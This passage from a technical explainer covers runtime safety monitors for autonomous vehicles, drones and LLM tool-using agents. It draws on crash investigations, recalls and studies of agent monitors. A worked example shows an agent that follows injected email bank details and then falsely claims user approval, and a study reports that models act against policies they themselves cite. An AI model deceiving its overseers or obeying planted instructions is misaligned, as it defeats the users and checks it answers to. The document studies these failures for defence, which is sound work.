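The rate may fall because the new planner needs fewer corrections or because the new monitor misses more hazards. Engineers can tell these apart by running old recordings through the new monitor and checking whether it still reacts to the hazards that the old one caught.

### NASA's check of every flight

NASA's Ames Research Center developed a system designed to carry out such checks on thousands of flights a day, for airspace that drone operators, air taxi companies and other parties manage together. *Near-Real Time Verification and Validation of Autonomous Flight Operations* describes its three parts. A data standard specifies which variables every participant must supply. An automated step then verifies each operation against rules and specifications, with a person involved where necessary. A further step validates the data, in a narrower sense than usual, by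 checking whether they are complete and good enough for an audit.

The result shows whether an operation stayed within known variation. For example, it could show whether a drone stayed in the airspace its operator had reserved. The system can also catch operators who reserve more airspace than they need. Because it examines every flight, it can find rare violations that a sample would probably miss.

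NASA states that the system can check thousands of flights within a few minutes, during operation or afterwards, while two or three experts would need hours or days to review one flight by hand. The developers tested it on thousands of real and simulated small-drone operations. NASA gives no rates of missed violations or false alarms, so the system's accuracy is less well established than its speed. Results that arrive minutes later are too late to save the flight being checked, but they may be early enough to keep the next drone on the ground.

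### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published a second-by-second account in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

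The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, while driving at 44 mph. The software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was moving into the car's path. It recognized the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

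The software then delayed emergency braking for one second, a pause Uber had added because it feared false alarms. During that second, the software could recheck the hazard or the human operator could take over, but the operator received no alert when the pause began. An alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Besides adding the pause, Uber had limited braking to 7 m/s² and its build-up to 5 m/s³, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum. If braking within these limits could not prevent a collision, the software did not brake hard to reduce its severity. Based on the NTSB's speed data, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the pause began. The table gives calculated speeds at the point of impact if the car had started braking immediately.

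| Braking from 1.2 s before the impact | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Uber's limits, without the pause | 35 mph |
| The same maximum, building up at 20 m/s³ | 23 mph |
| The full 0.92 g that the road allowed, at once | Stops 1.6 m short |

Removing the pause alone would therefore have reduced the speed by only about 4 mph. The last row assumes perfect brakes, and a delay of a tenth of a second would use up the 1.6 metres. After the crash, Uber removed the pause, raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³ and let the software brake hard even when it could not avoid a collision. It reported no increase in false alarms, although by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

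The car also had a separate backup, Volvo's automatic emergency braking, but this was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and there was no rule for which command the brakes should follow if the two conflicted. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the others. These results assume ideal sensors, and Volvo was assessing its own product. Uber and Volvo solved both problems before testing resumed in December 2018.

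That left the operator as the only backup. She was looking down towards her phone, which had been streaming a television show, and the NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor oversight of its operators. In autumn 2017, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one, a change to the backup that called for new evidence. The car already had a camera facing the operator. The share of time operators looked away from the road would have been a good leading indicator for the claim that they would intervene. Uber did not install a system to measure this and alert supervisors until after the crash.

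Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. By the usual formula, even 50,000 trips without a fatal crash support only the claim that fatal crashes occur on fewer than one in about 17,000 trips. Few of those trips can have included someone crossing the road in the dark.

### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver struck a pedestrian in a crosswalk and threw her in front of an empty Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi stopped, but its fallback manoeuvre then made her injuries worse. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from investigations that Cruise commissioned.

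| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The other car hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 s | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 s | The robotaxi's software sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 s | It stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over |
| 5.8 s | Wheel slip triggers a slowdown |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet |

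In its summary of the investigations, Cruise describes the robotaxi's collision with the pedestrian as unavoidable. But Koopman cites the engineering investigation's finding that braking 0.78 seconds before impact would have prevented it, even allowing for delay in the brakes. Stopping from 18.4 mph within 21.5 feet requires a deceleration of 5.2 m/s² if the brakes act at once, which is well within a car's ability on a dry road. The software was slow to react partly because it had lost track of the pedestrian after another car hit her, although that collision was in view of the robotaxi's cameras.

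The robotaxi moved again because its collision detector had classified the impact as coming from the side. The car was supposed to stay in place after some collisions and pull over after others so that it would not block traffic. A map error contributed, because the software did not recognize that the car was already in the outermost lane. Remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving.

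Pulling over is a safe backup only if the processor has located everyone near the car, including anyone under it, whereas staying put doesn't require this information. Koopman therefore recommends that the car wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision, even if it holds up traffic. A much simpler check ended the dragging. When the car could not move as commanded, it entered a degraded mode and slowed down, without detecting the person who was causing the wheel to slip. Without this check, the dragging might have continued for up to 100 feet.

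Cruise estimated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each of its 950 recalled vehicles drove 50,000 miles a year, the fleet would have between one such collision every two years and almost five a year. Even the lower rate justified a repair before driverless service resumed.

#### Evidence that did not reach the right people

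Cruise (2024) filed a report with California's utilities regulator in which the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how the company handled the crash. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood and saw pieces of skin two to three car lengths from where the car had come to rest. Remote staff had seen the car pull over. Yet Cruise initially classified the event as a minor collision. The full video was ready at 2:14 a.m. At 3:45, an engineer posted that the car had dragged the pedestrian, having worked this out from other data. Staff weren't notified that the video was ready until 6:28, when the rest of the car's data had finished uploading.

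More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed regulators that day. In the briefings, Cruise played or tried to play the video but did not mention the dragging, and connection problems probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing the video clearly. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first two written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. A rule to class any event with a person under a vehicle as the most serious kind, and to send the recording to safety engineers at once, would have avoided much of this delay.

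### Recalls in 2025 and 2026

A robotaxi recall usually means a software update and a report to NHTSA, so the cars rarely go to a workshop. Sometimes the update comes before the report. In May 2025, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covered 1,212 driving systems with software older than a November 2024 release.

Waymo found the problem behind its 2026 flooding recall in its own operations. On 20 April, an empty car encountered a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* dates the first operational changes to the same day. Waymo reported the defect on 1 May, according to NHTSA, which counted 3,791 affected systems. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) reports that Waymo tightened weather limits and updated maps while engineers worked on a permanent repair.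 Waymo restricted the operating domain first and repaired the software later, which is the right order for a large fleet.

People outside Waymo drew attention to a problem with how its cars behaved around school buses. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company acknowledged that its cars could stop for a bus and then drive on before the bus had switched off its flashing lights or retracted its stop arm. Waymo finished installing a corrective update on 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after it was installed, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The count shows that the update did not end the problem, but not whether the rate fell, because the later period was long and Waymo's fleet was growing. To determine the rate, NHTSA needs to know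 how often the cars met a stopped school bus before and after the update.

Closed freeway lanes led to two recalls within half a year. In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 systems because, NHTSA said, the cars could enter a closed construction zone and continue driving at speed. Several had driven past signs saying the ramp was closed, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo began installing an update on 16 June so that the cars would detect and avoid such zones, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*.

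In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. It cited three entries into construction zones near Burlingame and a car that tried to pass a police vehicle slowing traffic (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*). Days later, Waymo filed two more recalls covering all 4,488 of its vehicles, one for entering closed freeway lanes and one for failing to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counts 11 entries into closed lanes and says the cars were to stay off freeways until Waymo had a final remedy.

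Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem. That helps explain why a vehicle's own monitor might miss it, because a car can keep a safe stopping distance while driving in a closed lane. To catch the problem, the monitor needs rules about closures and police instructions, and a perception system that recognizes them. A second recall for nearly the same hazard is the kind of pattern that Ratiu and colleagues' indicator for failed repairs should detect.

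### Reporting duties at the end of 2026

In the United States, NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01 requires companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. In 2023, Cruise had to file its first report within a day. Since an amendment in June 2025, companies have had to report serious crashes within five days and less serious ones monthly. A Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report on 28 January.

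Such reports can start an investigation. NHTSA began examining how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians after two required crash reports and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. But the order covers only crashes, so when a robotaxi passes a school bus or enters a closed lane without hitting anything, NHTSA depends on complaints, videos and its own questions. A separate rule requires a manufacturer to notify NHTSA within five working days of determining that its vehicles have a safety defect.

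UN Regulation No. 157, which applies in the EU but not in the United States, covers cars that keep their lane automatically on motorways. These cars must record when the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over or starts an emergency manoeuvre. The manufacturer must monitor safety-relevant incidents and report critical ones to the authority that approved the car. For fully automated vehicles, EU Regulation 2022/1426 adds requirements for an audited safety management system and for reporting on vehicles in service. A UN working party approved a broader draft regulation for automated driving in January 2026, but it could not take effect before 2027.

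The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data throughout a system's life and to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. These duties do not apply directly to cars and drones that need approval under the EU's vehicle and aviation laws, because the Act largely leaves them to those laws. They would apply to, for example, an AI safety component in a city's traffic control system. The duties for such systems were originally due to start in August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2027.

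### What an update makes out of date

Updating the primary function can make the monitor's thresholds wrong even if the monitor is unchanged. Suppose a monitor warns when a network's internal values look unfamiliar, and engineers set its threshold so that 5% of successful runs trigger a false alarm. A retrained network may produce different internal values for the same images. If they are generally higher, the old threshold may cause false alarms in a third of successful runs. If they are lower, the monitor may hardly ever warn. The engineers have to recalibrate the threshold with runs of the new network.

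Small changes elsewhere can have the same effect. If new motor software makes a drone's braking smoother by adding 0.1 seconds of delay, the takeover threshold at 15 m/s must grow by 1.5 metres. Changing the planner also invalidates earlier evidence about joint failures, because the new planner may make its mistakes in situations where the monitor is weak.

When companies assess each update, UL 4600 requires them to consider whether the safety performance indicators also need to change. For instance, if a new planner normally brakes later, a harsh-braking threshold from the old version may count ordinary driving as an intervention. The standard also requires companies to link field data to the configuration that produced them, so that engineers don't mix results from different versions.

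Some earlier evidence remains useful. Brake tests still apply if the brakes and the way the software uses them have not changed. Engineers can also run stored recordings through the new version and examine every decision that differs from the old version's. But a recording cannot show how other drivers would have responded to a different decision, so the company needs simulation and then a gradual release. Cruise installed its correction for the pullover problem in its supervised test cars first and said it would update the driverless fleet before resuming service.

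Countries differ on whether manufacturers need approval before installing new driving software. US federal law does not require it, although a state can restrict where the cars operate, as California did. UN Regulation No. 156 requires manufacturers to assess, before releasing an update, whether it affects a system that an authority has approved. If it does, they need the authority's agreement before installing the update.

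An operator also needs a way to restore the previous software version. But that version may not work with a new map or a recalibrated monitor, so engineers have to test the rollback before they release the new version.

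## Checking software agents that act through tools

An on-line processor can also check software that doesn't control a physical machine. Suppose the delivery company uses a language-model agent to answer customers and pay suppliers. The agent acts through tool calls, which are requests such as "send this email" or "pay this account". A separate program carries out each call and returns the result. A monitor between the agent and that program receives every proposed call before the program runs it, along with the earlier calls and the user's messages. The agent is the primary function, and nobody can verify it fully in advance.

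The monitor can allow, change, delay or refuse a call. For example, it can remove an outside address from an email or hold a payment until a person approves it. *Sapien* (2026) describes a system that returns each refusal to the agent so the agent can correct itself without involving the user. Wan and colleagues proved that repeated proposals can defeat a check that makes random errors, but repetition does not weaken a fixed rule that receives correct facts.

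### One rule in eight steps

Suppose the agent may not pay more than $500 unless the user has confirmed since the last change of recipient. In past-time temporal logic, the rule is

G ( *amount* > 500 → (no change of recipient since confirmation) ).

The monitor only has to store whether the user has given a confirmation that is still valid. Changing the recipient cancels the confirmation.

| Step | Event | Valid confirmation afterwards | Monitor's decision |
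|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent sets the recipient to account A | No | Allow |
| 2 | User confirms $800 to account A | Yes | – |
| 3 | Agent reads an email with new bank details and changes the recipient to account B | No | Allow |
| 4 | Agent proposes to pay $800 | No | Hold and ask the user |
| 5 | Agent writes that the user has already approved account B | No | – |
| 6 | User confirms $800 to account B | Yes | – |
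| 7 | Agent proposes to pay $800 again | Yes | Allow |
| 8 | Agent proposes a second payment of $800 | Yes | Allow |

At step 4 the amount matches what the user approved, so the problem can be detected only from the history. Step 5 has no effect because the monitor accepts confirmations only from the user. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a monitor built on this principle, which takes facts from tool results and the user's messages, never from the agent's claims.

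Step 8 shows a flaw in the rule, which lets one confirmation cover any number of payments. In NOMOS, each confirmation covers only one attempt, so even a retry after a failed payment needs a new one. Two payments of $400 would need no confirmation, so the company should also limit the daily total. No version of the rule can establish whether account B belongs to the supplier or to a fraudster who wrote the email, so the user has to find that out before step 6.

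### What differs from a vehicle

A monitor for a software agent has to compare each tool call with rules, the history and the company's records. It cannot simulate a backup manoeuvre and check that it ends safely, as a car's monitor can by calculating where the car will stop, because no comparable formula predicts what will follow from an email.

Stopping an agent can also leave a task half done. If an agent cancels a customer's flight and the monitor then refuses the new booking, the customer has no seat. The monitor should check the new booking before it allows the cancellation. The sequence of steps matters in milder cases too. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests, a shop permits only one modification per order, so an agent that changes the items first can no longer correct the address.

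Whether a tool call is harmful may also depend on its meaning. Sending a price list to a customer may be harmless, while sending it to a competitor may be damaging, even though the two calls differ only in the address. Technical rules can also miss what a call does. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) warn in *Can You Undo It?* that a database command beginning with SELECT, which normally just reads data, may call a function that does more than read.

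### Which actions the agent can undo

The closest counterpart to a recoverable set is the set of actions that the agent can undo. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that a program can always cut the agent's context back to an earlier point, but whether it can undo a change in the outside world depends on the action. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, finds that rollback is the rarest capability, and that rollback of outside effects such as payments and deletions is even rarer.

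Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for a true undo: a complete record of the earlier state must exist, the agent must already have the right to restore it, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. Deleting a public message fails the third condition. They graded 536 tools from R0, where there is nothing to undo, to R4, which includes sending content to outsiders. Of the 203 tools above R0, 115 were in R4. These grades are drafts. When Sufi rated 148 tools with AI assistance, only 75 of the ratings matched the draft grades, and most of the rest were stricter.

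Restoring an earlier state can also cause damage. In file tests, restoring a saved copy erased what someone else had written since the save. Merging the versions preserved that work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but it did not resolve overlapping edits.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that refuses any tool call whose effect can't be undone well enough. A person first lists what reverses each tool's effect and how much is lost in the reversal. Each step then gets a score from 0 to 1 for how fully it can be undone, and the whole sequence gets its lowest step score. The monitor refuses anything below 0.8. For example, if a cancellation fee counts as a 30% loss, a booking scores at most 0.7 and the monitor refuses it.

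The tests used τ²-bench, a simulation of customer service in which a second language model plays the customer. Average task scores rose in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and type of business. On airline tasks, four weaker agents gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1, while the strongest fell from 0.66 to 0.54, possibly because a strong agent makes fewer mistakes for the monitor to stop, but the monitor still blocks its legitimate calls that can't be undone. The scores measure completed tasks, so they do not show how much harm the monitor prevented.

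A monitor can ask a person for approval instead of refusing an action, but it may ask often. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs without attacks and found that their monitor would have asked for approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. Users who are asked that often may stop reading the requests. In 29 other runs, where an attacker had succeeded and the researchers could identify the harmful action, the monitor would have asked before that action every time. A simpler monitor that asked before every change to data would have caught 18 of the 29. The researchers' monitor would have caught the other 11 only because it treats a visit to a web page as a possible leak of data.

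### AgentSpec and its successors

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a small language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, before a bank transfer, if the recipient is not a family member, the monitor asks the user. The other possible responses are to stop, carry out a different action, or have the language model reconsider.

In one experiment, researchers gave an agent 750 requests for harmful or defective code in 25 categories. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. In two categories the rules flagged none of the 58 programs, because the agent had not written the defect it was asked for. Without those categories the share is 91%, which probably explains the published figure of "over 90%". The researchers then acted as the user and let 58 of the flagged programs run because they were harmless,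 so about one flag in six was unnecessary. In a second experiment, a simulated car obeyed the traffic rules in all eight scenarios.

Wang and colleagues took the driving rules from earlier work on the same scenarios and wrote the others by hand from descriptions of the risks in the test sets. The results therefore show that AgentSpec can enforce a rule once somebody has thought of it, but they are much weaker evidence about unforeseen dangers. Rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote from a tenth of the cases caught 87% of the risky code in the rest, and driving rules that it wrote without examples prevented violations in five of the eight scenarios. One of its rules for a household robot banned all pouring, including pouring water onto a plant.

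AgentSpec reacts when a rule is about to fail. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict violations earlier. It reduces each moment to a few true-or-false facts, such as "the stove is on" and "the robot is in the kitchen", and counts how often each combination of facts follows another in recorded runs. If the robot turned the stove on in 31 of the 184 steps that started from a given combination, the estimated probability of that change is 17%. The monitor uses these probabilities to calculate the chance that the run will stay safe, and intervenes if the chance falls below a threshold.

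The threshold affects both how early the monitor warns and how often it raises false alarms. In simulated driving, a threshold of 0.3 gave no false alarms on safe runs, but in one scenario the warning came only 0.01 seconds before the violation. With a threshold of 0.7, the earliest warning came almost 39 seconds before the violation, but the monitor raised a false alarm in every safe scenario.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that checks the order of an agent's tool calls. One rule, for example, requires the agent to identify a customer before opening that customer's order. Agent-C adds each proposed call to the history and uses a logic solver to check whether the rules still hold. If they do not, the language model has to generate a different call. The researchers proved that every call that passes this check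 meets the encoded rules.

The next table compares these systems with NOMOS. The unsafe shares measure different things, so the table shows each system's effect but does not rank the systems.

| System and test | Unsafe behaviour | Useful tasks completed | Added delay | Where the rules came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, household robot | Up to 79% of hazardous tasks in a category → 0% | 58.6% → 54.3% | About 1 ms per check | Written by hand from the test set's risks |
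| ProbGuard, stopping the robot | 40.6% → 2.6% | 59.4% → 10.4% | Under 50 ms per check | Unsafe states defined by hand, probabilities learned from 30 runs per task |
| ProbGuard, warning the robot's language model | 40.6% → 14.1% | 59.4% → 47.7% | Under 50 ms, plus the model's new answer | As above |
| Agent-C, retail | 62.3% of tasks → 0% | 25.5% → 53.3% | 44% more time per task, averaged over retail and airline | Benchmark's policy, encoded by hand |
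| NOMOS, airline | 66.3% of changes to records → 2.6% | 39.2% → 47.6% | 3 microseconds per check | Benchmark's policy, translated by a language model |
| NOMOS, retail | 30.8% of changes to records → 6.9% | 52.4% → 50.2% | As above | As above |

ProbGuard's two rows use the same threshold. Warning the language model let the robot complete over four times as many tasks as halting the robot did, but it also let through more than five times as much unsafe behaviour.

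Agent-C's score of zero violations follows from its proof, because the researchers tested it against the same policy they had encoded. The rise in completed tasks is more informative. With the same language model, AgentSpec rules raised completion on the retail tasks to 37.4% and did slightly better than Agent-C on the airline tasks. Stronger agents gained less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a monitor already followed the policy in 93% of retail tasks and 70% of airline tasks, and Agent-C raised its completion rate by about four percentage points on retail tasks and two on airline tasks. Today's agents are stronger, so they may gain even less.

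### From a written policy to working rules

NOMOS uses a language model to translate each clause of a company's policy from ordinary English into a rule, choosing from a fixed list of conditions. Conventional software then checks whether the rule can work. These checks found structural defects in 37% of the candidate rules for the airline and 13% of those for the shop. One retail rule blocked every tool until the agent had identified the customer, including the two tools that identify customers, so no conversation could have got past the first step. In a separate test without any of these checks, 8 of the 14 airline rules could not function. However, the checks mostly examine rules one at a time, so they can miss two rules that work separately but block each other.

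A rule can also run as written and still be wrong. For a telephone company, the translation forbade the agent to request payment while a bill was overdue, the only time it should. Yu and colleagues found this by replaying old conversations. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. Replay works well for fixed rules. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) compared checks on recordings with simulated live checks for 2,975 tool calls, and every decision was the same. As with recorded drives, though, a replay is no longer realistic once a decision changes.

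Unlike Agent-C's score, the NOMOS violation rates come from a separate set of rules that the researchers wrote by hand, which makes them better evidence, with some reservations. On airline tasks, the agent made 116 changes to records with the monitor and 353 without it. The rates also depend on what counts as confirmation. If one "yes" covers a whole list of announced changes, the unguarded airline rate is 36.8% instead of 66.3%. The monitor also wrongly refused some cabin upgrades because it treated them as forbidden flight changes. The scoring rules contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets of rules could not reveal it.

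Yu and colleagues also used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent reads. AgentDojo includes no policy, so they wrote one for each of its four settings, and revised the banking policy after seeing its effect on ordinary tasks. In banking, successful attacks fell from 46.5% to zero, but success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 79.2% to 70.8%. In the worst setting, success on ordinary tasks fell by as much as 76 percentage points. The monitor blocks actions on targets the user has not named, and many legitimate tasks require the agent to find the target in a document. Because the policies were written for the test set, these results are weaker evidence than those from τ²-bench, which comes with its own policies.

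### Rules, classifiers and judges

*Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) tested three open-weight models and found that they do not reliably avoid actions that they judge to break the policy. Even a capable agent therefore needs a separate check, which designers can build in three main ways.

| Method | Coverage | Cost and delay | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit rules | Only what somebody has encoded | Work to write and test them; usually microseconds to milliseconds per call | Stops every call that breaks an encoded rule, if the facts are correct |
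| Learned classifier | Cases like those in its training data | Labelled examples; one run of a usually small model per call | A measured error rate on similar cases |
| Second language model as judge | Any policy that people can express in words | One more model call per decision | A measured error rate, which can change with the model or the wording |

Yu and colleagues compared their rules with a judge that reads the whole conversation before each change to a record. Task success did not differ significantly, but the judge needed 347 extra model calls in 250 conversations, and the average conversation took 37 seconds with the judge and 21 with the rules. A smaller judge running on the company's own computers did significantly worse than the rules. In Kamath and colleagues' retail test, a judge called DynaGuard cut completed tasks from 25.5% to 9.6%, and the agent still broke the policy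 in 23% of tasks.

Judges also get plain facts wrong. When Yu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 159 calls, its verdicts differed from their scoring rules on 77. In 30 of these cases, the records showed that the judge was wrong. For example, it rejected some cabin changes on the grounds that the customer might already have flown, although every flight was in the future. Another 43 differences were about the meaning of the policy, mostly how much one confirmation covers. A fixed rule does not settle that question either, but it does apply one answer consistently.

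Some designs combine the methods. In *ActGov* (2026), a language model extracts facts, such as whether an account number came from the user or from an email, and explicit rules then make the decision. The decision is easy to inspect, but it will still be wrong if the model gets a fact wrong. *Think Before You Act* (2026) combines a learned model, which chooses from a fixed set of answers, with code that checks the facts. For the delivery company, rules would suit payment limits and confirmations, while a classifier or judge could look for emails that reveal information they shouldn't. A person should decide when a mistaken approval would be seriously harmful and irreversible.

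### Robots driven by foundation models

A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data, and some now turn camera images and spoken instructions directly into robot movements. Such a robot needs checks on both the meaning of its instructions and the physical consequences of its movements. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) reviews the research and proposes a check before each movement that can authorize, modify or block it, switch to a fallback, or escalate to a person. The check covers the meaning of the instruction, the reliability of the robot's picture of its surroundings, the machine's limits, the site's rules and the next few seconds of motion. The proposal also requires a fallback and a record of the decision. The paper, whose author heads a company in this field, finds no line of research that supplies all of these parts and reports no experiment that combines them.

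One of Or's examples is a warehouse robot told to go to a pallet. It moves at 1.2 m/s, reacts in 0.25 seconds, brakes at 1.6 m/s² and keeps a margin of 0.2 m. By the usual formula, it needs

1.2 × 0.25 + 1.2² / (2 × 1.6) + 0.2 = 0.95 m.

If something blocks the robot's view and the robot can rely on only 0.8 m of clear space, the monitor must not authorize the movement. It could instead reduce the speed to 1 m/s, at which the robot needs 0.76 m.

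Suppose the robot's map is out of date and shows the aisle as clear. Checking the instruction reveals no problem, because moving to a pallet is harmless. The motor controller accepts the speed because it relies on the map. Every component keeps working while the robot drives towards the obstacle, which is why Or calls this a silent failure. To prevent it, the monitor has to check the map's age and reliability as well as the clearance it shows.

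Some robots use a world model, a learned model that predicts the results of each possible action. A world model could give software agents the predictions they lack, but it brings a new risk. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a planner comparing many actions tends to favour those whose results the model predicts too optimistically. If the model loses track of an obstacle behind a shelf, the planner may choose a path through the obstacle because it looks clear and short. A monitor that uses the same world model would also approve that path, so it needs a separate distance sensor.
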